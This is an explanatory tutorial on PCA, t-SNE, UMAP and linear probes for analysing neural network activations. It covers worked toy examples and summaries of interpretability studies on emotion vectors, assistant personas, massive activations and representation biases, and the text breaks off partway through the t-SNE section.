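# Dimensionality reduction and linear probes for analysing neural network representations

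## Activations as points in space, and three questions about them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, using constants called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them until the outputs are good. A person cannot interpret one of the resulting lists by reading it, so researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, collect many lists and treat each as a point in space. Dimensionality reduction condenses each point to a few numbers, often two, so that a person can see how the points are arranged. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a chosen property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, can be predicted from the points.

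### From an input to a row of numbers

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers a network produces at one layer for one input. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a separate vector for each token, so identifying a vector requires the token position as well as the layer.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers pass information to one another through a running activation vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token during training. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, computes something from them and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all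 the layers so far. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last word of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

An invented model has a residual stream of only three numbers, and its input is the sentence "Paris is in France". The embedding of the last token is (3, −1, 0). Layer 1 adds (6, 1, 1), giving (9, 0, 1). Layer 2 adds (2, −2, 0), giving the activation vector after layer 2, (11, −2, 1). Real residual streams have hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to Elhage and colleagues.

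Running *n* inputs and recording the activation vector at the same layer and position each time gives a table with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the number of entries in the vector. Here is such a table for four sentences (*n* = 4) and *d* = 3.

| Sentence | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 11 | −2 | 1 | true |
| Paris is in Spain | 5 | −10 | 1 | false |
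| Madrid is in Spain | −5 | 10 | 1 | true |
| Madrid is in France | −11 | 2 | 1 | false |

The label comes from a person, not from the network, and the table contains none of the network's weights. Dimensionality reduction and probes both use only the table, so they need little compute and apply widely, but this also limits what they can establish.

### Directions, values and variance

Each row of the table is a point in three-dimensional space. With thousands of columns, nobody can picture the space, but the arithmetic stays the same. A *direction* is a unit vector, which is a list of *d* numbers whose squares add up to 1. An activation's value along a direction is their dot product, which we get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

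One example of a direction is *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The value of "Paris is in France" along *u* is 0.6 × 11 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = 5. The other three sentences, in table order, have values of −5, 5 and −5, so both true sentences are at 5 and both false ones are at −5. No single column separates them like this. In columns 1 and 2, true and false sentences alternate from the highest number to the lowest, starting with a true one.

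*Variance* measures how widely a set of points spreads along a direction. It is the average squared distance of the values from their mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u\cdot x_i - \overline{u\cdot x}\right)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the *i*-th row and the bar marks the mean. Along *u* the mean is 0 and the variance is 25. Along *v* = (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to *u*, both Paris sentences have the value 10 and both Madrid sentences −10, so the variance is 100. Variance depends on the inputs as much as on the network. Had the table held only the two true sentences, the variance along *u* would have been zero, and truth would have left no trace in the spread of the points.

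### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the truth of a sentence or a position in a line of text. In the invented model, truth lies along *u* and the city along *v*. The linear representation hypothesis is that real networks also store many of their features as directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation vector as the sum $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$, where each $w$ is the direction of one feature and each $a$ is how strongly that feature is present. In the invented model, "Paris is in France" is 10*v* + 5*u*, plus a constant 1 in the third column.

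They expect this because most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A weighted sum is a dot product with a list of weights, so a later layer needs only a single step to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. The feature may still depend on the input in a complicated way.

A network can also store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. It causes interference, because a strong value for one feature looks like a weak value for others, but the interference is small when few features are present at the same time. A layer can therefore store a feature that the next layer cannot recover accurately. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) accordingly makes two separate assumptions: that a layer represents a feature linearly, and that the next layer can recover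 it linearly with some precision.

The claim that all features are directions is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including days of the week and months of the year, which language models arrange in a circle. A curve or surface like this, on which the values of a continuous feature lie, is called a *manifold*. The weaker claim that some features are directions has a great deal of support, but it is hard to refute because finding features that are not directions does not contradict it.

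Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of Othello games. Probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time when distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing "my" pieces from "your" pieces. Even good directions are approximate. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they can change from one layer or language to another and are rarely exactly perpendicular.

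Some directions coincide with a single column. In the residual stream, individual columns are not special, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Layers also contain neurons, which are single numbers that the network passes through a nonlinear function one at a time. This gives us more reason to expect a neuron's column to mean something.

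Researchers disagree about how well individual neurons correspond to intelligible concepts. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are intelligible, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Probes and dimensionality reduction can use any direction in activation space, so they do not depend on whether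 individual neurons are intelligible.

### Three questions

A researcher with a table of activations can ask how the points are arranged, what information can be decoded from them, and how the network produces and uses that information. These questions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Dimensionality reduction is used to study *arrangement*, and it needs no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most. t-SNE and UMAP draw neighbour maps, which are flat pictures that keep nearby points close together where possible. The pictures can be informative because inputs that share many features tend to lie close together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats, which form their own region because they share furriness, pointed ears and many other features. Colouring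 the points by label afterwards doesn't move them. The method therefore shows whatever dominates the table, which may not be what the researcher cares about. For the four sentences, the direction of greatest variance is *v*. Keeping only that direction puts Paris and Madrid far apart but loses the difference between true and false sentences.

*Reading* is the business of the linear probe, which does need labels. The researcher names a property, labels the inputs and fits a weighted sum of the columns to predict the labels, leaving the network unchanged. A property is *decodable* if a stated kind of probe predicts it on data that the probe was not fitted to. Lee and colleagues give the linear case a precise form. Fix a model, a place in it, a feature with true values $y(x)$, and a distribution $D$ of inputs; write $h(x)$ for the activation vector at that place. The feature is linearly represented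 there if some weights $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\ell\left(Wh(x)+b,\ y(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. Change the model, the layer, the definition of the feature or the inputs, and the answer may change too.

The kind of probe matters because information can be present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract. The four rows of the table all differ, so each row determines which country its sentence names, but no linear probe can separate the France sentences from the Spain sentences. The two France rows have the same midpoint as the two Spain rows, (0, 0, 1). A linear probe that put both France rows above its threshold and both Spain rows below it would have to put that midpoint on both sides, which is impossible. *Understanding intermediate layers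 using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the same gap with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person would need the photograph to recognise the danger in time.

Neither method can show how the network *produced* an activation or how later computation *uses* it. The row (11, −2, 1) would be the same if layers 1 and 2 had swapped contributions, so the table cannot show how the network arrived at it. The table also cannot show what the network does with it next. Lee and colleagues find that the literature often conflates the claim that a feature has become decodable with the claim that later computation relies on it. They hold that a probe alone can support only the claim about decodability.

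Testing whether the network uses information in its activations requires an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes an activation vector partway through a run and lets the network continue from there. The researcher then compares the output with that of the unmodified run.

Suppose the invented model writes "true" or "false" after each sentence. Subtracting 10*u* from the row for "Paris is in France" gives (5, −10, 1), which is the row for "Paris is in Spain". If the model's answer switches to "false", the network *uses* the direction, because moving the activation along *u* changed the output as the direction's supposed meaning predicts. If the answer stays the same, the later layers don't use *u*, even if a probe can read truth from it accurately.

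Probe weights are a poor guide to what such a test will find. The CS 221M lecture slides *Probes* explain why with an example about students. Those who pass a final exam tend to have higher grades and to have handed in more assignments, and the two are correlated. A classifier fitted to both can give grades a positive weight and assignments a negative one, and it may still predict very well who passes. It would be a mistake to conclude from these weights that students should hand in less work.

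### How the methods came into use

PCA long predates modern neural networks, and van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), but pictures of what networks had learned became common only in the 2010s. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) used PCA to draw the 1,000-dimensional vectors of countries and their capitals in two dimensions. The picture showed an orderly relation between the two groups, although the training included no explicit information about what a capital was. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) made t-SNE maps of an image network's activations and saw clear clusters by meaning, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, in a late layer but not in an early one. They also trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations, though mainly to improve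 image recognition. Alain and Bengio used such classifiers to study the network itself, named them probes, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a model. In ResNet-50, an image network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, the error of their probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they measured, almost never rising between layers. The linear separability of the categories before the final layer was a by-product of training, which put direct pressure only on the final layer to make them separable.

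## Principal component analysis: the directions of greatest variance

PCA replaces the columns of an activation table with perpendicular directions, the principal components. The activations vary more along the first component, PC1, than along any other direction. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to PC1, and so on. A few components often hold most of the variance, so a researcher can plot those and set the rest aside, although the rest sometimes contain information that the network relies on.

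### The procedure

PCA starts by *centring* the table, which means subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column. For the four sentences about Paris and Madrid, the means are 0, 0 and 1, so centring only changes the third column, from 1 to 0 in every row. The centred rows are (11, −2, 0), (5, −10, 0), (−5, 10, 0) and (−11, 2, 0).

Next we form the *covariance matrix*, a *d* × *d* grid that records how the columns vary together. If $\hat X$ is the centred table, then for the four sentences

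$$C=\frac{1}{n}\hat X^{\top}\hat X=\begin{pmatrix}73&-36&0\\-36&52&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual columns. The −36 means that sentences with a high number in column 1 tend to have a low number in column 2.

The matrix also gives the variance along any direction $p$, which is $p^{\top}Cp$. To find the direction that makes this largest, we use the *eigenvectors* of $C$, which are the directions that $C$ stretches without turning:

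$$Cp_k=s_kp_k$$

The stretching factor $s_k$ is called the eigenvalue and equals the variance along $p_k$. A covariance matrix has *d* perpendicular eigenvectors, so we can write any direction as a mixture $p=\sum_k c_kp_k$ whose squared coefficients add up to 1. The variance along $p$ is then $\sum_k c_k^2s_k$, a weighted average of the eigenvalues. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so PC1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The same argument, restricted to directions perpendicular to PC1, gives PC2.

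In the example, the eigenvalues are 100, 25 and 0. PC1 is *v* = (0.8, −0.6, 0), the city direction, and PC2 is *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the truth direction. PCA recovers both features without labels here because they are perpendicular and have different variances. If the features had been 60 degrees apart, PCA would still have returned perpendicular components, so at least one would have mixed city with truth. If their variances had been equal, any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would have been equally good.

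The last step is to *project*, which means computing each activation's value along each component:

$$z_{ik}=p_k\cdot(x_i-\bar x)$$

where $\bar x$ is the vector of column means. Plotting PC1 against PC2 gives the scatter plot that most papers print. Which end of a component is positive is arbitrary, because $-p_k$ is as good an eigenvector as $p_k$.

Some researchers also divide each column by its standard deviation after centring, so that no column dominates just because its values are large. This scaling changes the components, and it is hard to justify in principle for the residual stream, because the individual columns there have no special meaning.

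### How many components matter

The share of variance that component *k* explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them:

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

PC1 has 100/125 = 80% in the example and PC2 has 20%. To sum up a whole list of eigenvalues in one number, researchers use an *effective dimension*. One version is the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k s_k\right)^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

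If *m* components have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is *m*. For the four sentences, it is 125² / (100² + 25²) ≈ 1.5. Another measure counts the components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. The two measures can differ widely. If PC1 holds half the variance and 1,000 other components split the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4, but reaching 90% takes 801 components.

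Neither number measures how many components a task needs. Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) measured that in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, using the image network ResNet-18. Their copy of the network classified small images into ten categories with 92.5% accuracy. After each of its eight blocks of layers, they projected the activations onto the first few components and trained three simple classifiers on the result. In the last four blocks, components holding only 20 to 40% of the variance were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy at that block. From the sixth block on, this required only two or three components.

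The other 60 to 80% of the variance may carry information rather than noise. Harley and colleagues think the late activations had gathered tightly around one average per category. Ten equally spaced averages would spread over nine directions with about 11% of the variance each, so two or three directions would hold 22 to 33%, and the rest would mostly repeat information about the categories. In the earlier blocks, the low-variance components added new information, since a linear classifier kept improving as it received more components, up to the full set. Harley and colleagues advise against the common habit of keeping only enough components to reach 90% of the variance.

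### What goes into the table

PCA can find different things depending on what the rows represent. With raw activations, each row is one token or one sentence, and PC1 captures whatever varies most across the inputs, which for the four sentences is the city.

A researcher interested in truth could instead average the rows for each condition. The two true sentences average to (3, 4, 1) and the two false ones to (−3, −4, 1). This cancels out the city, so PC1 of the two averages is the truth direction *u*, which accounts for 100% of their variance. Averaging by city would give *v*, also with 100%. PCA itself uses no labels, but the researcher used them to group the rows. The resulting shares of variance describe differences among the chosen conditions, not how prominent those differences are in ordinary activations.

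The third option is to take the difference between the activations of paired prompts that differ in one respect. Subtracting the false sentence's activation from the true one's gives (6, 8, 0), or 10*u*, for both Paris and Madrid. Centring these differences would subtract their mean, which is what the researcher wants to find, and leave only zeros. The researcher can instead skip the centring, or reverse the subtraction in half of the pairs so that the differences average to about zero but still lie along *u*. With ordinary centring, PCA of the differences shows how the effect of the change varies from pair to pair.

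### Emotions and personas in language models

Two studies from 2026 applied PCA to per-condition averages, and in both PC1 had a clear interpretation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, with a character in each story feeling that emotion. They recorded the residual stream about two-thirds of the way through the model and averaged it over each story from the 50th token onwards. They then averaged these story averages for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions, which gave 171 vectors.

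They also used PCA to clean these vectors. They ran emotionally neutral text through the model, found the components that accounted for half of the variance in the resulting activations, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. The main findings were the same without this step.

The first principal component (PC1) of the emotion vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues compared these components with human ratings, which were available for 45 of the emotions. PC1 correlated with rated pleasantness (r = 0.81) and PC2 with rated intensity (r = 0.66). Psychologists often treat pleasantness and intensity as the two main dimensions of human emotion.

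Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, and suspect that a much simpler model of word meanings would show a similar structure. They treat it as a check that their vectors make sense. The first two components accounted for only 41% of the variance, and in some layers intensity was split between PC2 and PC3. In the study's interventions, adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity made the model prefer that activity more. But those interventions used the vectors for single emotions, so they are not direct evidence that the model uses PC1 itself.

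The second study concerns the characters a chatbot can play. Developers train a language model to answer as a helpful assistant, but a user can ask it to be a pirate or a ghost. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles. They used five sets of instructions for each role and asked 240 questions under each set. Another model rated how fully each response was in character. For each role, the researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations separately over responses that were fully and partly in character, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

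Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. PC1 had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The roles had nearly the same positions along PC1 in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less consistent. On PC3, two of the models had a correlation of 0.56 and the third was almost unrelated to either.

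Lu and colleagues then placed the model's default behaviour in this space. On PC1 it was 3% of the way across the range from the most extreme role, while on the next nine components it was between 27% and 50% of the way from the nearer end. They concluded that PC1 roughly measures similarity to the default assistant.

Across 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the total variance. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. The 70% figure covers only the differences among role averages, where averaging has cancelled out most other variation.

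For their interventions, Lu and colleagues mostly used a simpler direction called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. Its cosine with PC1 (the dot product of the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular) was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities, and pushing them along PC1 worked about as well. They recommend the difference of averages for replications because PC1 might not be the assistant direction in another model.

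The direction also depends on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) repeats the calculation in 30 other languages for Qwen3-32B, one of the three models. The cosine between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent runs in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so sampling noise explains little of the low Swahili figure.

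Some components are harder to name. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) interprets ten components meant to capture sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, by checking which output words each direction makes more likely. One end made analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale" more likely, while the other did so for words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "correct", along with rare fragments of code with no evident connection to sycophancy.

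### When a few huge activations dominate

Variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme activations can determine PC1. Suppose 1 activation in 128 has the value 1,000 along some direction and the others have the value 0. The variance along that direction is (1/128) × (127/128) × 1,000², or about 7,750. If the variance along all the other directions totals 100, PC1 holds nearly 99% of the total variance and describes the difference between one token and the other 127.

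Language models do produce activations like this. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found huge values in a few fixed columns and at a few token positions. In LLaMA2-13B, they occurred in columns 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token of the text, whatever that token was. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that once such a vector emerges at a certain layer, its direction stays nearly the same across later layers and different inputs. PC1 can therefore be very stable while revealing almost nothing about a text's meaning.

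The effect on PCA is large. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) computed PC1 from 50,000 middle-layer activations in each of ten language models. Its share of the variance ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then varied the data or the model to see what the share depended on.

| Model | Change | PC1 share before | PC1 share after |
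|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 7 | leave out the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths | 99.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | leave out the first token position | 97% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, middle layer | leave out the first token position | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | use stretches of 2,049 tokens instead of 128 | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| DINOv2-base (images), layer 8 | use a version trained with extra "register" tokens | 96.2% | 4.0% |

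The third row shows that dropping the first token does not always remove the extreme values, because in some models they also occur elsewhere. The fourth row shows that input length alone can change the result for the same network, which matters when comparing studies. At 128, 512 and 2,049 tokens, the variance along PC1 was about 7, 2 and 0.5 times the variance in all other directions combined. This ratio fell roughly fourfold each time the length grew fourfold, as we would expect if each input contained about the same small number of extreme tokens.

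Measures of effective dimension have the same problem. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many components it took to reach fixed shares of the variance in various models. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers and recovered only at the end. The collapse coincided with extreme values, of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, where the count did not collapse. Linear probes could still read grammatical properties such as tense and number from the middle layers with high accuracy, so the collapse did not mean that the models had lost this information.

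Any score based on variance can be distorted in the same way. Delisle and Tan studied sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation using a small number of learned directions. Theirs explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

Researchers can leave out the extreme tokens, or remove PC1 and analyse what remains. Removing PC1 from the network itself can affect how the model runs, because the extreme values help to create "attention sinks", tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention. Delisle and Tan therefore put the PC1 part back before letting the model continue. The emotion and persona studies probably avoided most of the problem by averaging over later tokens and then subtracting an overall mean.

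### When random steps draw a smooth curve

A plot of PC1 against PC2 sometimes shows the points along a neat arc, and it is tempting to conclude that the network has organised something along a curve. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that pure chance can give the same picture. They studied a random walk, in which a point moves by adding a new random step to its last position:

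$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

The steps $\xi_t$ are independent and average to zero. In a space with many more dimensions than there are steps, any two steps are almost perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them. Positions close in time are therefore close in space, and the walk almost never returns to an earlier position.

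PCA turns this pattern into waves. After *n* steps, with *n* large, the value along component *k* at time *t* is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$, and the component's share of the variance is

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

PC1 therefore explains 61% of the variance and PC2 15%, even though the walk had no preferred direction. Since $\cos 2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. Other pairs of components give more elaborate looping figures called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

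Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50 at 1,500 consecutive steps near the beginning, in the middle and at the end of training, and plotted how they changed. The plots from the middle looked very much like those of a random walk. The main difference was that PC1 held more variance than the formula predicts, which suggests that the weights were also drifting in a consistent direction. The formula is therefore a useful baseline, because only the departure from it needs further explanation.

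The same mathematics applies to points other than weights. Average activations for positions 1, 2, 3 and so on in a text could also form an arc simply because each average resembles its neighbours and differs from distant ones by many unrelated changes. The arc would accurately describe how similar the averages are to one another, but it wouldn't show that the network uses a curve to compute anything. Later sections discuss two cases with additional evidence: the circles in networks that do modular addition and the curve a language model uses to count characters.

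### When a direction is too weak to detect

PCA estimates the components from a limited number of inputs, and with few inputs even pure noise has a direction of greatest variance. Statisticians study this with the *spiked covariance* model. Each activation consists of noise with the same variance in all *d* directions, plus a signal along one direction *w*. Let θ be the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise in any single direction. When *d* and *n* are both large, PC1 reveals something about *w* only if

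$$\theta>\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

This is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue is about what it would be with no signal, and PC1 is almost perpendicular to *w*.

For a residual stream with *d* = 4,096 columns and *n* = 1,024 inputs, *d*/*n* = 4, so the signal's variance must exceed √4 = 2 times that of the noise. The threshold is this high because noise alone produces eigenvalues of up to (1 + 2)² = 9 times its true variance, and the signal must be distinguishable from these. PCA therefore cannot find a direction with θ = 1, even though it has twice as much variance as every other direction.

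Crossing the threshold doesn't make the estimate good straight away. Above it, the squared cosine between PC1 and the true direction is

$$\cos^2=\frac{1-\dfrac{d/n}{\theta^2}}{1+\dfrac{d/n}{\theta}}$$

With *d*/*n* = 4, a signal of θ = 3 gives a cosine of 0.49, which is still an angle of about 60 degrees. At θ = 10, the cosine is 0.83.

More inputs help, but weak signals need a great many. Detection requires *n* to be greater than *d*/θ², which is 4,096 inputs for θ = 1 and about 410,000 for θ = 0.1. Averaging within conditions is often more effective. Averaging 1,200 independent responses divides the noise variance by 1,200, which would raise θ from 0.1 to 120. With 275 such averages as the rows, the detection threshold is √(4,096/275) ≈ 3.9, far below 120. Real responses aren't fully independent, so the gain is smaller, but averaging helps to explain why the emotion and persona studies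 found clear components.

Labels also help to find *w*. If the signal takes two equally common values and θ = 1, PCA does not find *w* from the same 1,024 inputs, but the difference between the two class averages has a cosine of about 0.45 with it.

The variance of real activations differs greatly between directions, so the formula is only an approximate guide. In practice, a weak feature is usually harder to detect than the formula implies, because strong features can obscure it as well as noise.

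### When equally important features differ in variance

A network can learn two features equally well and rely on both, yet give one of them far more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks on tasks where the relevant features were known exactly. More data would not solve this problem, because it arises even when PCA estimates every component perfectly.

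In the basic experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to give two separate yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was simply the value of one input, *A*. The hard answer depended on four other inputs:

$$f_{\text{hard}}=(W+X+Y+Z)\bmod 2$$

This feature is 1 if an odd number of the four inputs are 1, so knowing three of them doesn't help without the fourth. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. The two features were statistically independent, and after training the network computed both perfectly on new data.

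Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature could explain in the layer just before the output. Both features play the same role there, since the network only has to take a weighted sum to produce each answer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. For features that split the inputs evenly, a tenfold ratio in variance means that the two groups of points are about three times as far apart for the easy feature as for the hard one.

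A plot of PC1 and PC2 showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no visible trace of the hard one. The plot alone could make the network's computation look very simple. To test what this simplification loses, Lampinen and colleagues had the network compute its answers from only the top components. With two components, it got every easy answer right but performed at chance on the hard ones, where it needed at least four components to do better. When they trained networks on additional easy features, the hard feature moved to still later components.

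They also intervened on the activations to check that the network uses both features. Adding or subtracting the difference between the average activations for a feature's two values could reverse the network's answer on that feature for every input, without affecting the other answer. A smaller change was enough for the hard feature, as expected from the smaller distance between its groups. The hard feature's low variance therefore did not mean that it mattered less.

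The order in which the network learned the features is part of the explanation. The network mastered the easy feature almost at once. Even before training, a linear probe could read that feature from this layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

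The other part is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. To compute "exactly one of *X* and *Y* is 1", for example, a network could check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "*X* without *Y*" and "*Y* without *X*" separately. These methods leave different intermediate results in the activations, so the variance due to the computation is spread over several directions, and only some of it lines up with the final answer. To account for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every possible combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. This closed the gap only when they also trained the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

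Besides difficulty, a feature's frequency and the order in which it is reported affect how much variance it accounts for. Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier tended to account for more variance near the output.

The general pattern had exceptions. In ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape accounted for the most variance, although colour was the easiest to learn. In the simple network, some combinations of training settings led to slightly more variance for the hard feature than for the easy one. A researcher therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that easy features always have too much variance. These were also small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the size of the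 gap could be quite different in a large language model.

One objection is that "bias" is the wrong word, because the hard feature does involve a different computation and its lower variance has real consequences, such as the smaller change needed to reverse an answer. On this view, the difference PCA finds is a real property of the network. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic, but reply that their main concern is the conclusions researchers draw. Whatever we call the difference in variance, someone who treats variance as a measure of importance will study the easy feature and overlook the hard one. This reply is convincing for PCA. The 50% and the 5% are both accurate measurements, and the error is to read them as a ranking of how important the features are to the network.

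Ignoring variance would not work either, because many dimensions contain only noise. The simple network gives only two answers, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can affect them directly, and many of the others are noise. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the network's behaviour and checking which parts the known components can account for. In their example, interventions on the easy feature would never change the hard answers, so a researcher would know to keep looking.

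## t-SNE and UMAP: maps that preserve neighbours

A plot of the first two principal components can leave out nearly all of the variance in the data. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia into 768-dimensional vectors. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and their scatter plot showed no clear clusters. In t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors, the paragraphs formed many clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

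PCA is a fixed linear projection, so a gap in a PCA plot is a real gap in activation space. t-SNE and UMAP instead position all the points together by repeated adjustment, without a fixed projection formula. The resulting neighbour maps make groups easy to see, but other features of the plot, such as the distance between two groups, may not correspond to anything in the activations.

### How t-SNE draws a map

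t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) first turns distances into probabilities. For an activation $x_i$, the neighbour probability of another activation $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. In the four-sentence example, "Paris is in France" is at a squared distance of 100 from "Paris is in Spain", 400 from "Madrid is in Spain" and 500 from "Madrid is in France". If $2\sigma_i^2$ is 100, the neighbour probabilities of those three sentences are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If it is 400, they are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20.

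The researcher doesn't set these widths directly, but chooses one number for the whole map, the *perplexity*, and the algorithm finds the width that gives each point this perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{j|i}\ln p_{j|i}\Big)$$

A point that splits its probability equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that get a substantial share of the probability. In the example, it is 1.3 for the narrow width and 2.7 for the wide one. t-SNE gives points in crowded regions smaller widths than points in sparse regions, which removes most of the information about how dense each region was.

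The algorithm then averages the two directions, because $x_i$ may be a close neighbour of $x_j$ without the reverse being true:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

These values add up to 1 over all ordered pairs. The positions on the map, $y_i$, have similarities of their own, which also add up to 1:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}w_{kl}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

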